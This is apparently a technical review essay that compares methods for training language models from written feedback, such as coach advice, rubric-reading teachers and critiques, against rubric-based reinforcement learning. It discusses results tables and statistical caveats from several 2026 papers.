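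Changing the advice during training can also do harm. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to rewrite prompts for video generators, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On VBench, a test of video quality, the student averaged 78.7 before training and 78.9 after learning from the teacher without advice. Giving the teacher fixed advice resulted in 78.6, and renewing the advice during training resulted in 77.1, with a jump in the loss at each renewal. They then kept the teacher without advice as the main target and added the effect of the advice as a correction, which they weakened wherever the advised teachers disagreed. This raised the average to 79.3. The poor results may not carry over to EL, because a larger teacher can help the student without any advice, whereas EL's default teacher begins as a copy of the student. But EL renews its advice even more often, with every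 response.

EL depends on the coach to give advice that is general enough, and instructing it to generalise does not always work. Ye and colleagues print three sample outputs, and one of them, from a role-playing task, is mostly a review of the response. It praises the text for respecting the character's emotional progression and staying close to the given scenario, and only at the end suggests that the same strategies could be useful in future.

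## What should the written feedback contain?

Instead of general advice, the teacher could read a full critique of the response, a correction of one particular mistake, or just the rubric, which requires no coach.

### Critique, rubric, directive or advice

Ye and colleagues compared four kinds of text for the teacher, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B as the coach. In one run, the teacher read a judge's full assessment, including its score and its comments on every criterion. In another, it read only the rubric. In a third, the coach chose one of nine ready-made directives for the teacher to read, such as "Improve factual accuracy and correctness of claims". If the coach failed to choose one, the teacher got no advice. The fourth run was ordinary EL, with general advice.

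| Training signal | Held-out score | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| RL with the judge's score | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Rubric only | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| One of nine directives | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| General advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The held-out score is GPT-4o's rating of responses to prompts that the student had not trained on. General advice came first on both measures. It raised the held-out score by 3.8 points, compared with 3.3 for the rubric alone and 1.5 for a single directive. Its lead was only 0.5 points over the rubric and 0.9 over RL, and either gap could be due to chance, because Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs or error margins for this test.

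The differences in IFEval accuracy are larger. The full critique lowered it by 3.4 points and the rubric by 2.4, while general advice raised it slightly. Ye and colleagues think that a teacher with evaluative text in its prompt writes like a critic, and that the student copies this. For example, if the prompt contains several sentences about whether a disclaimer meets its criteria, the teacher may favor an opening such as "This disclaimer clearly states" over the disclaimer itself. A student that does this would do badly on an instruction to reply with exactly three bullet points. The explanation is plausible, but the paper includes no examples of such responses.

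The wording around each text could also be responsible. The prompt with the critique asked the teacher to solve the problem "with improvements", and the one with the rubric warned that the response would be evaluated against it. The general advice and the directives appeared under a neutral heading, experiential knowledge, followed by a plain request to solve the problem. Nobody has tried the critique under that heading, so we can't tell whether the text itself or the wording around it made the difference. Hindsight is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rubric also lowered IFEval accuracy even though it doesn't refer to any particular response.

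### A teacher that reads only the rubric

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) builds a complete training method, RGSD, on the rubric-only approach. The student writes one response to each prompt and learns from a frozen copy of the original model, as in EL, but this teacher's prompt contains the rubric instead of advice. No judge or coach reads the response. The team found GRPO about as effective, but its GRPO runs needed roughly a million judge calls for the medical prompts alone. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses self-distillation with a rubric in the teacher's prompt.

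RGSD measures the gap between the models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½ (p + q)

For the disclaimer's next word, the student gave "for", "not" and "intended" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gave them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is 0.05, compared with a reverse KL of 0.21. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Reverse KL has no upper limit, so one position where the models disagree completely can have a much larger effect on the loss than it would under Jensen–Shannon.

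The method relies on models writing much better answers when they can see the rubric. With the rubric in the prompt, the original models satisfied 31 to 46 percentage points more of it, depending on the model and subject. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from 33 to 78 per cent on medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues also compare a model with and without the rubric, but they use the difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, to monitor RL, whereas RGSD trains the student to close the gap.

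Training gives the student only a small part of the original lift. After training, students without the rubric gained an average of 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science, which Rezaei and colleagues put at about 20 and 11 per cent of that lift. These shares are approximate because the team measured the lift and the gains on different prompts with different judges.

Much of the teacher's improvement from seeing the rubric probably can't carry over to the student's answers on new questions. For example, one medical prompt asks which disease results from a long-term lack of vitamin B1, and its rubric requires the response to name beriberi. A teacher given this criterion can satisfy it without any medical knowledge. The student may learn the fact from the teacher's probabilities, but that won't help it answer a question about vitamin C. The student is more likely to learn habits that many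 rubrics reward, such as defining a condition before listing its symptoms.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested whether a sample answer would teach more than a list of criteria. They had the original model write an answer with the rubric in its prompt, then gave the teacher that answer instead of the rubric. The table gives the best scores on medical prompts:

| Student | Before training | Teacher reads a sample answer | Teacher reads the rubric |
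|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |

They attribute the difference to coverage. A sample answer can miss some criteria and ties the teacher to one structure and style, while the rubric lists every criterion and leaves the wording open. The peak scores of three RGSD runs with the larger model varied by only about 0.4 points, so the 2.8-point difference for that model is probably real. The result may not apply to sample answers written by experts, because the ones tested came from the same small model that was being trained. The prompts also differed, as the one with the sample answer told the teacher to "think step by step and be comprehensive".

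The experiments give some support to the idea that evaluative text makes a teacher write like a critic. RGSD's prompt describes the rubric as hidden criteria and includes an instruction not to mention them. Yet when two Qwen3 reasoning models answered medical prompts with the rubric in view, 70 and 73 per cent of their reasoning traces referred to it, compared with almost none without the rubric. One trace, on a rare form of muscle paralysis, went through all thirty criteria by number. Excluding the reasoning from the loss, so that the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the final answer, improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

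### Feedback on one particular attempt

A rubric is the same whatever the student writes. An error message or a critique can show what went wrong in a particular attempt, but the teacher still has to turn that information into useful probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The teacher is a version of the current model whose prompt contains feedback on the student's attempt. In one example, the student writes a short program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions for the same program then differ from the student's mainly where the code sets the end of the range.

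In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B trained on 131 contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, a correct solution the model had found in another attempt. SDPO reached 48.8 per cent accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2 per cent. The feedback used half of each problem's tests and the final accuracy covered all of them, so the result measures progress on these problems more than transfer to new ones. All the training tasks had checkable answers, including the science questions and software tool calls in the other experiments.

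A further test varied what the teacher read:

| Teacher's extra information | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the student | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under assessment | 44.5% |

Errors and solutions were more useful together than separately, but adding the student's attempt made the result worse. Before training, a teacher that read the attempt produced a program with the same test outcome as the attempt 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a teacher that didn't. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that seeing the attempt biases the teacher towards repeating it, which makes the student explore less.

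This effect can build up during training. Suppose the student begins a disclaimer with "for" 60 per cent of the time and "not" 40 per cent. The teacher has the student's response in its prompt and predicts the same text again, so it gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever word the student chose. The best compromise between the two cases is again a geometric mean, now weighted by how often each case occurs, and it gives "for" a probability of 0.64. If the student reaches 0.64, the next target is 0.70, and the probability keeps rising until it settles at about 0.92. The student's original preference has become stronger, although the feedback favored neither word. This could also be why training diverged when Ye and colleagues gave the teacher the student's response along with the full critique, though they don't give a cause.

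Hübotter and colleagues also separated the effect of the information in the feedback from the effect of correcting each token individually. In one version, they averaged the teacher's corrections over the whole response, so that every token received the same number, as in GRPO. This still beat GRPO, although token-by-token correction worked better. Part of the benefit therefore came from the better information behind the signal, which helped even when reduced to one number per response.

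The benefit also depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, but SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ye and colleagues compared their four texts on a student and teacher of only 1.7 billion parameters. A larger teacher might make better use of a full critique, which could change how the four texts rank.

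Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the policy use the feedback to write a second attempt. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, criticises the first attempt by Llama-3.1-8B, which then tries again with the critique in its prompt. Training makes the second attempt more likely as a response to the original request, without the critique. The method still uses a scalar reward, which determines how strongly to reinforce each second attempt:

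advantage = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose a quarter of first attempts solve a puzzle and all second attempts do. Each second attempt then gets an advantage of 0.75. If the method compared the second attempts only with one another, as GRPO would, their advantages would all be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them. Another version of the method combines ordinary RL with training the policy to predict the critique.

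On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, GRPO reached 37 per cent accuracy, while learning from second attempts reached 80 per cent and predicting the critique reached 88 per cent. The gains in competition maths were much smaller. Answers to both kinds of problem can be checked, but the team also trained on creative writing, which a judge scored from 1 to 10. On LitBench, a set of story-writing prompts, GRPO scored 6.8, learning from second attempts 8.8, and predicting the critique 8.4. A judge's score is weaker evidence than a solved puzzle, but of the experiments on attempt-specific feedback, this one is closest to the tasks EL is meant for.

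Song and colleagues then replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, which made learning from second attempts less effective on both maths and Knights and Knaves. They did not repeat this test with creative writing, where "incorrect" would mean little. The scalar reward remained in place throughout, so the result also shows that written feedback can help a method that still uses scores.

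### Training the coach

EL's coach is told to write general advice but gets no feedback on whether that advice helps. Chen and colleagues gave their coach this feedback. Their coach reads an attempt by the actor, a model that stays unchanged, and writes eight alternative sets of notes. The actor tries again with each set in its prompt, and the coach gets a reward of 1 if the actor succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO then makes the more successful notes more likely. In the version that rewards transferable advice, the reward is the actor's average success on seven or eight other problems.

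The table gives the actor's accuracy when the coach's notes concerned the same problem or game:

| Actor and task | No coach | Untrained coach | Trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.4% | 23.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 3.8% | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 61.4% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 67.7% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 75.8% | 81.9% | 82.9% |

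Training helped most in the games, which have hidden rules for a coach to uncover. The coach's choice of what to pass on also mattered. When Qwen3-1.7B reread its entire first attempt at a maths problem instead of the coach's notes, its accuracy fell from 61.4 to 54.3 per cent.

A coach rewarded for success on the same Frozen Lake map noted the positions of the holes and a route to the goal. When the reward was for success on other maps, the coach described the rules of the game and a strategy for crossing any grid, which is the kind of advice EL needs.

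A coach trained only on maths also gave better advice than an untrained one on harder competition problems, text games and IFEval. A program can check the results of all these tests, though Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as generalisation beyond verifiable tasks. Training a coach for essays would require a judge to score each guided essay, which would bring back the scalar reward, this time to train the coach.

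### Information or a different prompt?

Any change to a teacher's prompt can alter its probabilities, even if the added text is useless, so a student's improvement after distillation doesn't show that it learned anything from the added information. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) measured the information's effect by comparing against a teacher that received none.

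One study trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, using teachers that read different versions of each solution. The six versions all had the same final answer and ranged from the answer alone to a complete reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. The student improved by 1.8 points when the teacher saw no solution and by 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem. A polished solution produced the largest gain, 3.1 points, and the complete trace produced 2.4. More than half of the largest gain therefore required no information about the problem's solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons.

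The teacher without a solution could still help because it reasoned at length before answering (thinking mode), while the student answered directly during training. The student learned from that difference and did better when the researchers tested it in thinking mode. EL has no such difference by default, so without advice its teacher would have nothing to teach at the start. The proportions in this study therefore don't apply directly to EL.

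How much a solution helped also depended on the model and on the student's responses. With SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every student the team compared had fallen below its starting accuracy. When the students wrote long responses in thinking mode during training, the solutions that had helped both models made them worse.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared full solutions with much more general hints. A large model wrote three hints for each maths problem. One named a suitable method or theorem, another described the problem without committing to a method, and the vaguest gave only its mathematical category. The hints averaged between 18 and 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the full solution, and none was allowed to include the answer. The table gives average accuracy on three maths competitions:

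| Teacher's extra information | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Description of the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The full solution worked best for the smallest model, but the best hint beat it by 1.4 points for the 4B model and 1.6 for the 8B. These figures use the best of eight checkpoints for each competition, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. However, when the team repeated those runs with three random seeds, the description and the category also beat the full solution on average at both larger sizes. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the teachers used thinking mode and the students did not, so part of every gain over the untrained model may not come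 from the hint.

Before training, the full solution changed the teacher's probabilities more than any hint did, at every model size. This weakens the bandwidth argument for written feedback. A long text can carry more information than a short one and move the teacher's probabilities further from the student's, yet still teach the student less. How much the student learns seems to depend on whether it can use the information on another problem, and naming a method may help with that more than working through every step.

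General advice about disclaimers is more like these short hints than a worked solution, so the results are encouraging for EL. But they come from maths, where the full solution contains an answer that the student will not have on the next problem. For writing, the most useful control would be a teacher that reads advice about an unrelated prompt. If a student trained on advice about disclaimers became equally good at travel writing, the gain would have come from generic good habits or from the presence of advice in the prompt, rather than from the coach's reading of each response. Ye and colleagues' comparison does not include this control. The closest run used nine directives, so the coach could give the teacher very little information about the response, yet it still produced about 40 per cent of the gain.

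## Does guidance beat rubric-based RL on held-out prompts?

In the Microsoft experiments, written guidance produced slightly better models than rubric-based RL on new prompts of the kind used in training. Other groups found that learning from a teacher given only the rubric works about as well as RL or somewhat worse. The highest scores in those studies came from methods that combine a teacher with RL.

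### Experiential Learning against RL

Ye and colleagues took their 7,500 training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained two policies, Qwen3-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo-3-7B. The feedback came from either the policy's own initial version or GPT-4o, which acted as the judge for RL and the coach for EL, using the same rubrics in both roles. Each trained policy then answered each of 250 new WildChat prompts four times, and GPT-4o scored the answers against rubrics.

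| Policy | Feedback model | Before training | RL | EL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Initial Qwen3-8B | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 78.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Initial OLMo-3-7B | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | 75.7 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

EL scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. On average, RL improved the models by 1.2 points and EL by 2.1. These are small changes. The score is probably the judge's 1–10 rating multiplied by ten, in which case a lead of 0.8 points is equivalent to about 8 in 100 responses being rated one point higher.

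The choice of feedback model mattered about as much as the choice of method. For Qwen3-8B, replacing its own feedback with GPT-4o's raised the RL score by 1.2 points, while keeping its own feedback and switching from RL to EL raised the score by 0.8. RL with GPT-4o as the judge therefore beat EL with Qwen3-8B as the coach. For OLMo, however, EL with the weaker feedback model beat RL with the stronger one, 77.1 to 76.8.

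The paper reports no repeated training runs or error margins for these scores. Suppose one method's lead over the other varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure). With 250 prompts, the average lead would have a standard error of 8/√250, or about 0.5 points. A lead of 0.3 could then easily be chance, while a lead of 1.4 probably would not be. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty. EL leads in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share the same test prompts.

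Each score is also an average over a run's three best checkpoints, out of about eight saved at ten-update intervals. The researchers seem to have chosen the best ones by their test scores. Choosing them this way makes both methods look better than they would on fresh prompts, especially a method whose scores fluctuate widely.

GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and scored the test responses, and in half the runs it also gave the training feedback. This overlap could favor either RL or EL. When GPT-4o was the judge, RL trained on the same kind of rating that the test used. But an EL coach can pass on preferences that aren't in the rubric, and GPT-4o might reward them in the test. Ye and colleagues say that a stronger evaluator gave the same relative trends, but they don't report its scores.

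The RL baseline used the judge's overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues had found to work better than a weighted sum of criteria. It is therefore a reasonable baseline, but not the best RL available, because it had no rubric dropout or evolving criteria. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which may suit one better than the other.

### A rubric-reading teacher against RL

Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD, their method with a rubric-reading teacher, with GRPO on RubricHub, a collection of prompts with automatically generated rubrics. GRPO had GPT-4o-mini as its judge and used sixteen responses per prompt. GPT-5.4 then graded answers to 300 new prompts in each domain. The table shows the percentage of the rubric that each model satisfied at its best checkpoint:

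| Policy | Medicine: before | GRPO | RGSD | Science: before | GRPO | RGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 32.4 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 39.8 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 50.3 |

RGSD led in five of the eight comparisons, with an average lead of 1.8 points in medicine and 0.6 in science. Rezaei and colleagues describe the overall result as parity. Their averages include two other benchmarks, and they treat differences below one point as ties because most results come from single runs. On the RubricHub prompts alone, parity fairly describes the results for the two Qwen2.5 models but is somewhat cautious for Qwen3-8B, where RGSD led by 3.9 and 2.6 points.

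GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge, so the team repeated the GRPO runs for Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. In science, GRPO's best score rose to 39.2, which put it ahead of RGSD's 35.9. In medicine it rose to 36.7, level with RGSD's 36.8. The team did not repeat the test with the Qwen3 models, on which RGSD had its largest leads.

### Teaching first, then RL alone

*RELAY*, from Alibaba and two Chinese universities, uses stronger judges throughout. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on Gunjal's medical and scientific prompts, with Qwen3.8-27B as the training judge. GPT-5.1 then graded answers to more than 2,200 new questions in each domain. One of the methods they compared was distillation alone. Like RGSD, it uses no reward, only a frozen teacher that is given the rubric.

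| Method | 1.7B, medicine | 1.7B, science | 4B, medicine | 4B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.87 | 47.79 | 48.56 | 62.60 |
| Distillation alone | 40.20 | 49.25 | 56.13 | 63.29 |
| GRPO | 42.15 | 52.79 | 58.41 | 68.36 |
| CriPO | 42.37 | 55.79 | 59.67 | 66.17 |
| RELAY | 46.77 | 57.00 | 64.43 | 69.80 |

Distillation alone improved every model but trailed GRPO in all four settings, by 2.0 to 5.1 points. Its validation scores peaked between steps 20 and 185 and then declined. Zheng and colleagues tested checkpoints near the validation peaks, so the later decline doesn't explain the gap with GRPO.

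RELAY starts with GRPO and distillation together:

total loss = GRPO loss + 0.01 × distillation loss

RELAY applies distillation only to responses with a positive advantage, or with an advantage near zero and a low reward. In the earlier example of four wellness disclaimers, C and D had positive advantages, so RELAY would apply distillation to them and leave A and B to GRPO. Zheng and colleagues argue that once a response contains an error, the teacher's predictions describe how to continue from that error. Learning them could encourage the policy to elaborate on a response that GRPO discourages.

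If all four disclaimers tied at 0.48, their rewards would give GRPO no direction for improvement, but the teacher could provide one. RELAY would select all four if 0.48 were below its cutoff, a moving average of the 30th percentile of the rewards in each batch. If they tied at 1.00, it would not select them. In a test with the smaller medical model, this selection raised the validation score by as much as 7.9 points during the first 200 steps. Supervising every response raised it by 6.8 points, or by 7.1 with the distillation loss halved to make the total amount of supervision about the same as with selection.

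The second part of the method decides when to remove the teacher. RELAY averages the distillation loss over the latest 20 steps and compares it with the average over the 20 steps before:

relative decrease = (earlier average − latest average) / earlier average

When the relative decrease in the average stays below 5 per cent for five comparisons in a row, training stops using the teacher and continues with GRPO alone. A fall from 0.200 to 0.192, for example, is a 4 per cent decrease. In the 400-step runs, the teacher was removed between steps 122 and 171.

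To test whether removing the teacher helps, Zheng and colleagues continued one medical run in four ways from step 200. By steps 360 to 390, the run without a teacher had gained 5.06 points, compared with 4.11 for the run with a weaker distillation loss, 3.76 with an updated teacher, and 2.88 with the original teacher at full strength. The timing of the removal seems less important. On the final medical test, removing the teacher at step 140, 171 or 200 gave scores of 45.8, 46.8 and 46.4. Keeping it to the end gave 44.2, still two points above GRPO.

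The teacher was still far better than the student when distillation stopped helping. With the rubric in its prompt, the teacher scored 90.5 on a set of medical questions, while the student scored 40.4 at step 140. The distillation loss had by then fallen by about two thirds, but it measures only the relative probabilities of the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. By the end of the distillation stage, the two models' most likely next tokens still differed 56 per cent of the time. From step 100 onward, the weight changes computed from distillation also had almost no consistent relation to those computed from GRPO. Matching the teacher more closely was therefore no longer a reliable way to raise the score.

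RELAY's lead over GRPO ranged from 1.4 to 6.0 points. The confidence intervals exclude zero for all the in-domain differences the team tested, but they account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. They don't include variation between training runs, because the team trained each configuration only once.

### Guidance for particular criteria

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, used distillation more narrowly, to repair two weaknesses of GRPO. First, if no response in a group satisfies a criterion, the policy never gets credit for it. Second, responses that satisfy a criterion can still have low scores overall. In the paper's example, four responses earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. Only the two 4-point responses satisfy a certain one-point criterion, but each has an advantage of −0.23, so training makes the behavior less likely. When Qwen3-4B was trained on medical prompts,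 more than a quarter of the prompts had at least one criterion with this second problem.

When every response in a group misses a criterion, CriPO gives the current model the group's best response and the missed criterion, and prompts it to revise the response. CriPO trains the student on the resulting probabilities, but only at the tokens where they differ most from the student's own. When GRPO would wrongly discourage a criterion, CriPO instructs the model to remove the text that satisfies it. Tokens that become very unlikely under this instruction probably express the criterion, so CriPO cancels their negative advantage or replaces it with a small positive one.

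Xia and colleagues also found that distillation alone scored 2.2 to 4.9 points below GRPO on new prompts in both domains, while CriPO scored 2.1 to 3.5 points above it. But they tested every model after 400 steps, and in Zheng's runs distillation alone peaked long before that. Testing this late probably made distillation look worse than it would have earlier in training.

CriPO's advantage was less consistent when Zheng and colleagues reproduced the method. It beat GRPO in three of their four settings, once by only 0.2 points, and lost by 2.2 points in the fourth. At the published distillation strength, the policy's choice of tokens quickly became much more random, so they used a fifth of that strength. Zheng and colleagues developed a competing method, so their reproduction may not show CriPO at its best, but it does suggest that CriPO is sensitive to how it is configured.

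*RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, deals with criteria that all responses in a group fail or all meet. These criteria do not affect GRPO's comparison within the group, and they made up 61 per cent of those checked while Qwen3-4B trained on medical prompts. The initial model met a sample of the failed criteria only 1 per cent of the time, but 91 per cent of the time with the criterion in its prompt. RuACT therefore uses such criteria to instruct a teacher. It first checks that a response written with the criteria in view scores higher overall than every ordinary response. Only 45 per cent of the guided responses passed this check, so guidance on one requirement often made responses worse on others or brought no overall gain.

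For criteria that every response meets, RuACT does not use a teacher. It divides each one into narrower criteria on which the responses differ, and gives them half of the original weight. "Uses clear language" might become separate checks for jargon and sentence length. The result is still a scalar reward, but a more discriminating one. The table shows scores on new prompts, as graded by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

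| Method | 1.7B, medicine | 1.7B, science | 4B, medicine | 4B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.26 | 55.67 | 53.55 | 70.08 |
| With the teacher only | 43.82 | 58.42 | 55.15 | 70.53 |
| With narrower criteria only | 43.24 | 58.16 | 55.50 | 70.47 |
| Both (RuACT) | 43.35 | 58.83 | 56.34 | 70.59 |

The narrower criteria helped about as much as the teacher. Another scalar method did nearly as well as both together on the larger medical model. It discards groups in which all responses have the same total reward, and it scored 56.29, compared with 56.34 for RuACT. GRPO with ordinary rubric distillation added scored 55.59. Guidance can thus improve on GRPO, but so can a better use of scores. (*RuACT* also lists low scores for distillation alone. These are quoted from *CriPO* under a different judge and do not match the figures in that paper's own table, so they are not a fair comparison.)

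### Why the comparisons disagree

Researchers have tested whether the strength of the judge or the choice between advice and a rubric could explain these conflicting results. They have not separately tested the length of training or the kind of prompt.

A stronger judge helps RL, as Rezaei and colleagues' science result shows. It cannot help RGSD, which has no judge. In EL, however, a better feedback model improves both the judge and the coach. When Ye and colleagues switched to GPT-4o, EL's lead fell from 0.8 to 0.3 points with Qwen3-8B but rose from 1.1 to 1.4 with OLMo. Judge strength can therefore explain why a rubric-reading teacher lost its lead in one study, but EL would not necessarily lose its lead too.

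The coach's advice may teach more than the rubric, but it scored only half a point higher in the one direct comparison, Ye and colleagues' test with Qwen3-1.7B. Even the rubric-reading teacher was slightly ahead of RL in that test, so the advice alone cannot explain the opposite result in *RELAY*. None of these studies tried a coach's advice on the medical and scientific prompts where distillation did badly.

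Training length could matter more. The EL and RL runs in the Microsoft experiments lasted about 88 updates. Zheng's runs used a similar number of responses, about 205,000 compared with 180,000, but split them into 800 smaller updates at the same learning rate. In the medical run with Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO's best validation gain was 5.6 points in the first 200 steps and 9.8 points over the full run. Distillation peaked much earlier, so a short comparison would tend to favor it. But longer training helps RL only while the judge remains reliable. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Rezaei and colleagues' GRPO runs on the Qwen2.5 models peaked and then declined before training ended.

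The kind of prompt may also matter. In *RELAY*, distillation alone achieved about three quarters of GRPO's gain in medicine but only 12 to 29 per cent of it in science. With a strong judge, Rezaei and colleagues likewise found GRPO ahead only in science, where seeing the rubric had improved the initial models less. *CriPO* does not show the same pattern, though its late testing makes its distillation scores hard to interpret. Medical and scientific rubrics often require particular facts, such as the name beriberi, that don't help with the next question. WildChat rubrics more often require qualities such as clear reasoning or a suitable tone, and lessons about these should transfer more easily. This would help explain EL's success, but testing this explanation would mean using the same method, judge and training length on both kinds of prompt.

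## Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Training on one kind of prompt can improve a model's responses to other kinds, but can also damage abilities the model already had. In the Microsoft experiments, EL with a fixed teacher was better than RL at improving responses to other kinds of prompts and at preserving existing abilities. Methods whose teacher reads only the rubric have had more mixed results. In mathematics, teachers that read full solutions have made reasoning models considerably worse.

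### Other open-ended benchmarks

Ye and colleagues tested their policies on four benchmarks not used in training. On AlpacaEval, WildBench and Arena-Hard, GPT-4o compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On Creative Writing v3, GPT-4o scores each piece against a rubric. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, and the others from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Feedback model | Method | AlpacaEval | WildBench | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing |
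|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | Before training | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Initial Qwen3-8B | RL | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Initial Qwen3-8B | EL | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | RL | 38.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | EL | 37.4 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | Before training | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
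| OLMo-3-7B | Initial OLMo-3-7B | RL | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Initial OLMo-3-7B | EL | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | RL | 44.7 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 77.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | EL | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.1 | 78.0 |

EL scored higher than RL in 14 of the 16 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Its average lead was 4.4 points on WildBench, 2.7 on AlpacaEval, 1.7 on Arena-Hard and 0.7 on creative writing. The WildBench scale is twice as long as the others, so the lead there is equivalent to about 2.2 points on their scale, no larger than the AlpacaEval lead. WildBench also takes its tasks from WildChat conversations, the source of the training prompts, so it tests transfer to harder requests of a familiar kind more than to a new kind of task.

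The one loss was on AlpacaEval, where RL with GPT-4o's feedback led by 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B. This difference could easily be due to chance, since AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives a win rate near 40 per cent a standard error of about 1.7 points. Creative writing is a clearer exception, because neither method raised OLMo's score by more than 0.1 points, and with GPT-4o's feedback both lowered it slightly.

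Feedback from a stronger model did not improve transfer to other tasks. Replacing OLMo's own feedback with GPT-4o's raised EL's score on held-out WildChat prompts but lowered it on all four other benchmarks. OLMo showed the same pattern under RL. GPT-4o wrote the WildChat rubrics, so its feedback may teach preferences that matter more on the WildChat test than on the other benchmarks.

Some of EL's lead in the pairwise comparisons could come from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. Ye and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates without correcting for length. In the experiments with online rubrics, that correction erased the fixed rubric's gain.

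### Transfer from a rubric-reading teacher

RGSD, whose teacher reads the rubric and no advice, transferred less well than GRPO in medicine and about equally well in science. Rezaei and colleagues chose each policy's best checkpoint by its score on RubricHub, the source of the training prompts, and then tested it on 300 prompts from HealthBench or ResearchQA. The table gives the change from the untrained model, in percentage points:

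| Policy | HealthBench: GRPO | HealthBench: RGSD | ResearchQA: GRPO | ResearchQA: RGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +4.7 | +4.3 | +11.3 | +10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 | +6.6 | +9.7 | +8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.8 | +2.6 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Average | +4.83 | +3.38 | +6.05 | +6.25 |

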